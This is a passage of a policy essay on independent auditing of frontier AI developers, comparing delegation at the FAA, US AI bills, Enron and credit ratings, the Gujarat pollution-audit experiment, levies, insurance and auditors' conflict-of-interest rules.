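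The representatives had two principals, the FAA and Boeing, but only Boeing paid and promoted them. This is the same problem as with Tirole's engineer and worker, except that the worker's employer had also hired the engineer.

The inquiries disagreed about how much delegation itself was to blame. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. In this case the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the transport secretary defended delegation as an effective system that needed improvement. The House committee was the most critical. It described cases in which FAA managers, using powers the agency had kept, overruled their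 own technical experts after Boeing objected, including one about the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

A regulator that keeps a power may also fail to use it in time. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency left the plane in service while Boeing worked on the software.

In December 2020 Congress made the FAA take back some of the powers it had delegated. The agency must now approve the individuals who act for it, and it may not delegate a safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. Congress left most delegation in place because there was still a shortage of engineers.

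AI auditors will usually be more independent of the developer than Boeing's representatives were of Boeing, so the case does not show that third-party audits fail. It is closer to a developer's own safety team signing off a model. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX at any point, but it had delegated so much of the technical work that it no longer knew when to refuse. An AI regulator with a veto but no testers of its own would have the same weakness, even if every auditor beneath it were honest.

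### The case for a public regulator

Some members of Congress want the government to examine AI models itself. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The lack of clearances is a serious concern because an evaluator who cannot see classified intelligence about weapons programmes may not know which of a model's answers would help such a programme.

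The bill he introduced with a Republican in November 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. That protects companies from endless delay, but anyone who kept the agency short of staff could weaken the review without changing the law.

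A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, focuses on emergencies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. As drafted, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that preceded it, because that attack began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties.

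Public regulators can be captured too, in ways that no auditor's contract would prevent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had influenced his decisions about a company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the investigation may find nothing. But the leading federal bill on AI audits would give the commerce secretary the power to shut down a model.

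Choosing between public and private oversight also leaves open who must act on what the examiners find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also reports that a paper she co-wrote warns of capture and "regulatory moats", rules that keep competitors out.

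### What the new laws hand over

American legislators have so far delegated the middle of the ladder. None of the following measures lets a private body block a model.

| Measure | Work for outside bodies | Powers that officials keep | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory yearly compliance audits | Fines | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Audits for developers that want them | Designating auditors | Law; criteria due by 2028 |
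| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yearly compliance audits; continuing adequacy assessments of the largest developers | Licences, fines and emergency orders | Bill in committee, under revision |
| White House Accord | External audits | None that a court could enforce | Signed; voluntary |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer) | None required | Review before release | Bill in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | None required | Shutdown orders | Bill in committee |

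California and New York already required large AI developers to publish information about their safety practices, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit of those practices. The governor of Illinois signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), though another law firm, Latham & Watkins, gives the date as 7 July. The bill had passed the state's House of Representatives by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

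The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Each large developer must write and publish a framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the internal use of its models, so a developer cannot pass an audit by promising nothing. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and examines its internal controls, according to the law firm Clark Hill. But the auditor has no general duty to decide whether the precautions are good enough. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones are small for companies of this size.

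California's SB 813, approved on 9 September 2026, delegates much less than its references to independent verification might suggest. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO) and what it must show. The agency will look for expertise in assessing AI risks and independence from the companies being assessed. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the state does not endorse any model that an IVO has examined.

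The law also lacks the protection from lawsuits that Ball and Fathom wanted as an incentive. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This preserves victims' rights but leaves developers with little reason to volunteer.

SB 813 could still matter through the standards it produces. The agency must set up working groups to help identify these standards, and the groups must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If the engineers steer the groups towards standards their employers already meet, another state or an insurer might later make those standards compulsory.

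The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the six companies signed in September, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, a committee of each company's board and an external auditor. If a company ignored a serious fault found by an auditor, the accord would give officials no legal means to make the company fix it. An executive order of 2 June also set up only voluntary government access to models, for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model more widely, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

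### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious of these measures, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill separates compliance audits from adequacy assessments and assigns them to different kinds of developer.

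A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would continually assess whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company, and report at least every six months.

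The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is an incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage. An IVO would therefore have to decide, for example, whether faster drug discovery justifies a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an incident. Engineers may be able to estimate the chance roughly, but they have no special authority to decide whether the public should accept it. A developer could also always argue that the benefits are larger than they look. A Commerce Department official would have to approve each IVO's methods before licensing it, which leaves the government some control. The official would have more if the department published its own limit on the risk and left the IVO to judge whether a developer stayed within it.

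When an IVO finds a weakness, it recommends a correction. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the IVO then has a week to judge whether that is enough. A developer that refuses access or fails to respond faces fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine simply for rejecting a recommendation, though the department's regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

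Emergency powers stay with the commerce secretary. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to him within 72 hours, and he may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it if he again finds danger. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

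This follows the ladder fairly closely, but it leaves a gap for safeguards that are inadequate but don't yet pose an emergency. Suppose an IVO decides that a developer's safeguards are poor and likely to fail within a few years. The danger may not be imminent enough for an emergency order. Unless the regulations required a repair, the developer could keep answering the IVO's reports without fixing the safeguards, and publicity might be the main pressure on it.

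The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small nonprofit might refuse to assess a model for fear that a lawsuit could bankrupt it. But the immunity also covers ordinary carelessness, so it removes much of the expected loss that might otherwise make an IVO report a fault, and leaves the threat of losing its licence as the main incentive.

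As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risks. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. Developers would follow one set of rules instead of several. But if they captured the federal system, Illinois could not respond by enforcing a stricter audit of its own.

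Trahan has since changed her mind about this part. An outline she released on 19 November would override only weaker state laws, though Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new text had followed. Lau and colleagues note that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

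Even if the bill became law in January 2027 with its present timetable, some of the largest developers might not have an IVO to assess them until the second half of 2028. The licensing rules would be due in July 2027, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

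## Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), but developers would hire them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls it a serious flaw in the current proposals that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. The essay also covers a pilot in Connecticut, where the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs.

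Whoever pays for a service usually chooses who provides it, but the two roles can be separated. Someone who takes a dispute to court may pay a fee without choosing the judge, and a patient in a public health service may choose a doctor whom taxpayers pay. Choosing an auditor probably gives a developer more influence than paying it. A developer that pays a fixed fee has little influence over an auditor it can neither pick nor dismiss. But a publicly funded auditor would still have to please developers if developers decided who got the work.

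California's SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, lets an IVO charge the companies it assesses "reasonable market rates" but bars it from accepting terms that "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". The IVO must also tell the state each year about changes in its funding that bear on its independence. These rules stop a developer from promising a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year. Even without a written clause, an auditor knows that it may lose the client if its report is harsh.

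### When the client pays

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work, which the Los Angeles Times (2002) described as consulting. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the newspaper that auditors lose clients if they say no too often and could end up in jail if they agree to everything. He thought it was too early to know whether the fees had influenced Andersen's judgement.

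The fees gave Andersen a motive, but they don't prove that it acted on it. The case is still evidence against relying on an auditor's reputation to keep it honest. Andersen had a worldwide business at stake and lost nearly all of it in 2002, when a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. One possible explanation is that the partners who dealt with Enron would have suffered immediately from losing such a client, while the risk of ruin was remote and shared by the whole firm.

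Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which severely restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says this part of the system seems to be working so far. It expresses more concern about credit-rating agencies, which still earn a great deal from other services. In 2015 Moody's reported $2.3 billion of revenue from ratings and $1.2 billion from the rest of its business. A similar restriction on AI auditors would affect a company like Accenture, which sells consulting, more than a nonprofit like METR.

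Credit ratings also provide rare evidence of what happens when the payer changes. Investors used to pay for bond ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging bond issuers instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during those years, and that the difference disappeared once issuers paid both. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had a stronger motive to please the issuer, either because it expected higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

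However, a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. This would mean S&P had been too pessimistic before. The two findings could both be right if issuers told the agencies more once they became customers, and the agencies also favoured their most valuable customers.

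Investors also have a stake in ratings, since someone who already owns a bond does not want an agency to downgrade it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors can favour the client's position, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who might notice. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings but argues that ending issuers' payments would not be enough to make ratings accurate.

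The same could happen if an AI developer's customers paid for audits. A bank that had spent two years building its services on a model would have little reason to welcome a report that the model was unsafe.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing both who pays the auditor and who chooses it comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

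In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report, and could close a polluting plant or have its electricity cut off.

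A plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. The plants that reported paying for an audit paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them.

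The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them in the old system and put the other 233, chosen at random, into a new one with four differences:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
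3. Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

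Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants in the old system, without warning auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare the auditors' figures with independent ones under both systems.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for soot and dust just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
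| Engineers' readings for soot and dust just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the legal limit for soot and dust, whereas the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have favoured figures just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) because these made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Some auditors still did this under the new system, but far fewer.

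Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did so in the second. The share of readings that the same firm reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. This is a reason to doubt that licensing good auditors will be enough, because all these firms held certificates and their honesty still varied with the terms on which they worked.

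### Whether the pollution fell

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants from both groups. Plants in the new system averaged 0.21 standard deviations less pollution (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

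The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, so they had little to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time. For plants below one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

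The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real because the same plants had records of violations. They tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

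The plants received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. An auditor with higher pay but no back-checks could pocket the extra money and still invent the readings. With back-checks alone, plants could still look for an auditor known to be lenient. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than the work cost would still cut corners. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy payments, because the pollution that auditors reported rose abruptly when the payments began. But the researchers did not randomise that change, so something else could have caused part of the rise.

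### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat results support taking both powers away from a developer, but four differences make the case weaker for AI.

The first is measurement. Soot has a legal limit in milligrams, and a second engineer with the same equipment can check the first one's reading a few days later. An auditor of an AI developer can report some similar measurements, such as how often a model helps with a forbidden request in a fixed test. But much of the work is judging whether a safeguard would hold against a determined attacker, and two honest auditors could disagree about that. Paying for accuracy in such cases would mean paying auditors to agree with whoever did the back-check.

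Gujarat also had far more auditors, with 42 firms taking part in the study in its first year. If only three AI auditors could do a job and one had a conflict of interest, a random draw would choose between the other two. A developer could learn how strict each was and prepare for both.

An auditor also needs much longer to understand a frontier developer than to inspect a dye works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor must first learn a client's business. But Tirole's work suggests that a long relationship makes it easier for an auditor and a company to trade favours. A three-year assignment that neither side could end early or renew might be a reasonable compromise, although no experiment has tested it.

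The fourth difference is that the regulator in Gujarat acted on the reports. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity and often did. Accurate audits might change AI developers' behavior much less if the only consequence were a critical paragraph in a public report.

Gujarat's experience with audit fees applies fairly directly to AI. California lets IVOs charge "reasonable market rates", but in Gujarat the market rate for an audit was well below the cost of doing one properly. Plants wanted a certificate and had no reason to pay for measurements. If AI developers see audits the same way, competition will push fees down, and a law that caps fees at the market rate won't stop that. A minimum fee or a minimum number of working days would be more useful.

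### Paying auditors to find faults

A government that wants strict auditors might offer a bounty for each violation they find. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han tested this idea in 2023 with a mathematical model of regulatory markets, in which AI companies and private regulators gradually adopt whatever behaviour pays best. They warned that bounties could easily fail. Once regulators get good at catching unsafe companies, the companies behave better. The regulators then find fewer violations and earn less, so they stop investing in better tests, and carelessness becomes profitable again.

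The researchers recommended "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. A regulator that keeps companies safe therefore still earns money even though it has nothing to report.

The companies and regulators in this simulation are much simpler than real ones. The government must also discover what the regulator missed, which is again difficult when disasters are rare. Still, the recommendation resembles the Gujarat payments, where an auditor could earn the full amount for accurate readings whether the plant was clean or dirty. Bounties have a further disadvantage in AI, since an auditor paid for each fault it finds could report many trivial ones.

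### The options

There are at least six ways to arrange payment and selection for AI audits. None of them removes every source of pressure.

| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Remaining pressure on the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer can hire someone more lenient |
| The developer, at a fixed fee | A public body | Officials may prefer auditors who cause no trouble |
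| All developers, through a levy | A public body or fund | Large contributors can lobby for a lower levy |
| Taxpayers | The government | Ministers can cut the budget |
| Donors | The auditor and developer, by agreement | The developer can refuse, and donors have their own interests |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer has little reason to care about losses above the policy's limit |

Having a public body assign the auditor while the developer pays a fixed fee is probably the smallest change to the laws now in force or before Congress. Developers would still bear the cost, so the state would not need a new tax. If a developer could negotiate the fee, it could still punish a strict auditor. Duflo and colleagues point out that a fixed fee also protects the audited company, because an auditor it cannot dismiss might otherwise demand a large payment in return for a good report.

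Assigning auditors to developers only works if audits are compulsory. SB 813 leaves them voluntary, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could go without an audit. Illinois could assign auditors more easily, because its audits are compulsory and do not begin until 2028. Congress could also add assignment to the FRONTIER Act, since the Commerce Department would already have a list of licensed IVOs.

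There is little precedent in other industries for taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. After Enron, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported a weaker reform that would have required companies to change auditors regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not include it. Companies dislike explaining their business to new auditors every few years, and AI developers with secrets to protect would probably object even more.

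### A pooled levy

Under a pooled levy, every covered developer pays into one fund, and the fund pays the auditors. Suppose the covered developers together spend $60 billion a year on development, and the law charges them 0.1% of it. The levy raises

0.001 × $60 billion = $60 million a year.

A developer that spends $10 billion would pay $10 million. If a skilled auditor costs $500,000 a year, including salary, computing and overheads, the fund could pay for 120 auditors, nearly five times METR's technical staff. That would allow 20 for each of six developers.

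A levy at this rate would raise $60 million every year, while METR's reported funding commitments come to about $71 million in total, and it has to persuade donors again once that is spent. Oversight is also cheap compared with the industry it covers. At 0.5% the levy would raise $300 million, probably more than today's auditors could spend well, because the field is short of people as well as money.

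A levy makes an auditor less dependent on any one developer, because a developer the auditor criticises still owes the same amount and the auditor still gets paid. But developers as a group could press for a smaller levy or a more lenient fund. A developer that accounted for a third of the spending would supply $20 million of the $60 million, and officials might worry about it moving its work abroad. Setting the rate in law and keeping a year's income in reserve would make this pressure less effective.

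The law would also need to specify what the charge is based on. Companies could easily reduce their reported development spending, because they can book the same computers as a cost of either training models or serving customers. Revenue is harder to disguise, but a developer with a dangerous model and no products yet would pay nothing under a charge based on revenue. Computing power is more closely tied to the danger, but it would be harder to measure when machines are rented or shared.

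The Gujarat experiment does not show that a levy works, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves and the plants paid nothing for their audits. Plants that had to contribute might have lobbied against the scheme. A levy also does not settle who chooses the auditor. If each developer could still pick its auditor and send the bill to the fund, lenient auditors would continue to get most of the work.

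### Taxes and donations

Paying auditors from general taxation avoids bargaining with developers over a levy, but it exposes auditors to politics. The British AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than its American equivalent, even though most of the leading developers are American. A government that regards its AI companies as a national asset can give an auditor too little money to look closely, without ever instructing it to be lenient.

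Donations currently support many of the best-known evaluators, including METR. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, also says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier developers. With donated money, an evaluator doesn't have to rely on its clients for income and can study questions that no developer would pay it to study.

Relying on donors can also tie an evaluator's income to the developers it evaluates. Many rich people who care about AI made their money in technology, and some may own shares in a developer. If a damning report halves the developer's value, a donor whose wealth is mostly in its shares will have less to give the next year, even if he admires the report and never interferes with the evaluator's work. An evaluator that knows this has a financial reason to be gentle, much as it would if the developer paid it directly.

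A donation usually ties an evaluator to its funder less closely than a fee does. A donor who wants AI to be safe would defeat that purpose by rewarding silence, and an evaluator with 20 donors can afford to lose one. Pooled funds, such as those that support METR, spread the dependence further but make it harder for the public to see whose money is behind an evaluator. Publishing the names of large donors and their holdings in AI companies would help, as would multi-year commitments that donors cannot cancel after an unwelcome report.

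Philanthropy's more basic weakness is that it does not change who chooses the auditor. A developer can refuse to admit METR no matter who funds it. Donors also tend to fund work on the dangers that interest them, so loss of control over AI could receive close attention while fraud or discrimination received little. And donors can stop giving at any time, which makes donations an unreliable way to fund an audit that the law requires every year.

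### Making insurers pay

AI Frontiers' essay proposes replacing audits that developers buy with compulsory liability insurance, which would cover the harm their models might do to other people. The insurer would assess the developer because it would have to pay if something went wrong. An insurer that wrongly approves a model loses its own capital, whereas an auditor may lose a client or a licence some years later.

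LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, makes two arguments that strengthen this case, the first of which concerns what developers know. A regulator who writes detailed rules must decide in advance which precautions are worth taking, which is hard when nobody yet agrees on good practice. LawAI argues that liability instead grows automatically with the risk and leaves the company to find the cheapest way to reduce that risk.

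The other argument is that an insurer may pay for precautions that benefit many of its customers. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner pays the whole cost and so tends to spend too little. An insurer that covers the entire street gains from every house that does not burn, so it may pay for protection that no single owner would buy. Similarly, an insurer that covered most frontier developers might pay for better tests that all of them could use.

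Competition between insurers would also be less likely to weaken standards than competition between certifiers, at least for common accidents. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer, but an insurer that charged careless developers too little would soon pay more in claims than it earned in premiums, and would have to become stricter or leave the market.

That correction fails for rare disasters. An insurer could underprice the risk for ten years while paying its managers well and looking successful, as the credit-rating agencies did before 2008. An insurer also can't lose more than its policy limit, or its own capital if that is smaller. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion of damage, and a $100 billion catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. A $5 million audit would halve that chance.

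| | Insurer | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Average yearly loss without the audit | $1 million | $100 million |
| Average yearly saving from the audit | $0.5 million | $50 million |
| Worth paying $5 million? | No | Yes |

With these figures, the insurer would pay for the audit only if its policy covered at least $10 billion. A compulsory policy with a low limit could therefore make the public think somebody was checking for catastrophes when nobody had a financial reason to. The state could cover the largest losses itself, but that would give the insurer no more reason to prevent them.

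Insurers may also lack the information to do the job. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they cannot see which models their customers use, how those models are governed, or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. By then insurers had learned to price the risk, but they had not built the means to verify customers' precautions and had done little to reduce the risk.

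Some insurers may prefer not to inspect their clients closely. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that customers resist sharing internal data because an insurer might use it to dispute a claim. Insurers also fear that if they scan a client's network, find a weakness and do nothing about it, the client may sue them for negligence. This is trade press reporting about ordinary business customers, and a law could give insurers of frontier developers a right of access. Still, the reporting does show that a financial stake can sometimes give an insurer a reason not to look for problems.

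Many insurers do not want to cover AI now. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Mosaic, another insurer, said the industry sees the technology as too much of a "black box". Claims can be large even without a catastrophe. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google for $110 million over erroneous search results that it blamed for $24 million in lost sales in a single year.

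If no insurer would cover a frontier developer, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome that because they think a company should not build something too dangerous to insure. But insurers could then block a model, a power that legislators have so far been careful not to give to any private body, and they would use it to protect their shareholders. They might refuse a small developer with safe models because assessing it was not worth the effort, and accept a large one because it also bought profitable cover for its buildings and staff.

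Insurance is a more promising source of demand for auditors. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would allow an insurance market to emerge, since insurers could rely on someone else's examination of the models. The insurer might then choose and pay the auditor, and it would want an accurate report at least for the losses it had to cover. A public body would still have to commission its own audit for larger losses.

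## Conflict-of-interest rules for auditors' staff

Even if a public body chose the auditor and paid it from a levy, the auditor could send a team leader who owned shares in the developer. Independent funding protects the organisation, but its staff can still have conflicts of interest through their savings, former colleagues and careers.

Conflicts are common because people usually learn to examine an advanced model by helping to build one. METR's founder came from OpenAI. So did the founders of AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants to set standards for audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. A rule against hiring anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude many of the best candidates, and those left might depend on the developer's engineers to explain the model.

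### Shares

The least demanding rule is disclosure, under which staff declare their shares, their past jobs and any relatives who work for a developer. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be compulsory. Disclosure discourages an auditor from choosing a team whose ties would look bad when published, though it somewhat reduces the staff's privacy. But a reader who learns that the team leader holds shares still can't tell which findings, if any, the leader softened.

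An auditor who owns shares in the developer she audits has a financial motive to soften a bad report, and selling the shares removes that motive. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year and holds $2 million of the developer's shares. If a bad report lowered the developer's value by 5%, she would lose $100,000, or four months' pay. Shares in a rival could bias her the other way, since a harsh report might make them more valuable. A rule on shares should therefore cover all frontier developers, including those she does not audit.

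Selling shares can be difficult because employees of a privately held company can often sell only when the company permits it, and a large sale brings a large tax bill. American tax law lets federal officials postpone the tax on gains when they must sell to avoid a conflict of interest, but private auditors can't do the same. Auditors who sell also give up any later rise in the share price, and some good candidates would probably rather keep their shares than become auditors.

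Unsold shares can also give a developer leverage over a former employee. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the agreements. An auditor who had signed such an agreement might fear losing their shares for writing a critical report, even if the report did not affect the share price.

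Under a recusal rule, people with a conflict stay out of the affected part of the work. An auditor whose husband runs the developer's security team could leave security to her colleagues. Recusal works poorly when an auditor owns shares in the developer, because a bad finding about any part of the company can lower the share price. Recusal is also hard to manage in a small team. Only three people carried out the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, so one recusal would have removed a third of the team.

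### Jobs before and after an audit

A cooling-off period before an audit keeps people who recently left a developer from judging their own decisions or those of close colleagues. But it also excludes them while their knowledge is most useful, because AI changes so fast that someone who left a year ago may never have seen the model under audit.

A cooling-off period after an audit makes a future job less effective as a reward for leniency. Suppose a developer would pay an auditor $500,000 a year more than she earns now, and she plans to work for another five years. Each year she has to wait before taking the job reduces her potential gain of $2.5 million by $500,000.

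| Wait before she may join the developer | Extra pay over the five years |
|---|---|
| None | $2.5 million |
| 1 year | $2 million |
| 3 years | $1 million |

A one-year wait removes only a fifth of the financial attraction. It may do more by making the developer's promise unreliable, since the executive who hinted at a job could have left by then. A three-year wait would protect much better, but many young researchers would hesitate to take an auditing job that barred them from the largest employers in their field for so long.

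Studies of other professions differ on how much harm these job moves do. In 2016 the finance researchers Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Using other agencies' ratings of the same companies as a benchmark, they found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs. They found no sign that the analysts inflated other companies' ratings, so general leniency is an unlikely explanation.

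Ed deHaan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2015. They followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured the toughness of enforcement by the damages recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, the prospect of a job at a private law firm was associated with tougher enforcement, apparently because lawyers wanted to show their skill. However, the researchers found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

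The difference may lie in who was hiring. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants a strong litigator, and an SEC lawyer can show that skill by fighting a case hard. A company wants a high credit rating and gains nothing from an analyst who marks it down. AI auditors who move to a developer they have audited look more like the credit analysts, but a developer's safety team also needs people who can find faults, and it might hire an auditor because she found a serious one. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger in AI. For now, the evidence on credit analysts is a good reason to restrict moves to a company the auditor has just examined, and the evidence on SEC lawyers is a reason not to restrict other moves.

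### Rotation and other services

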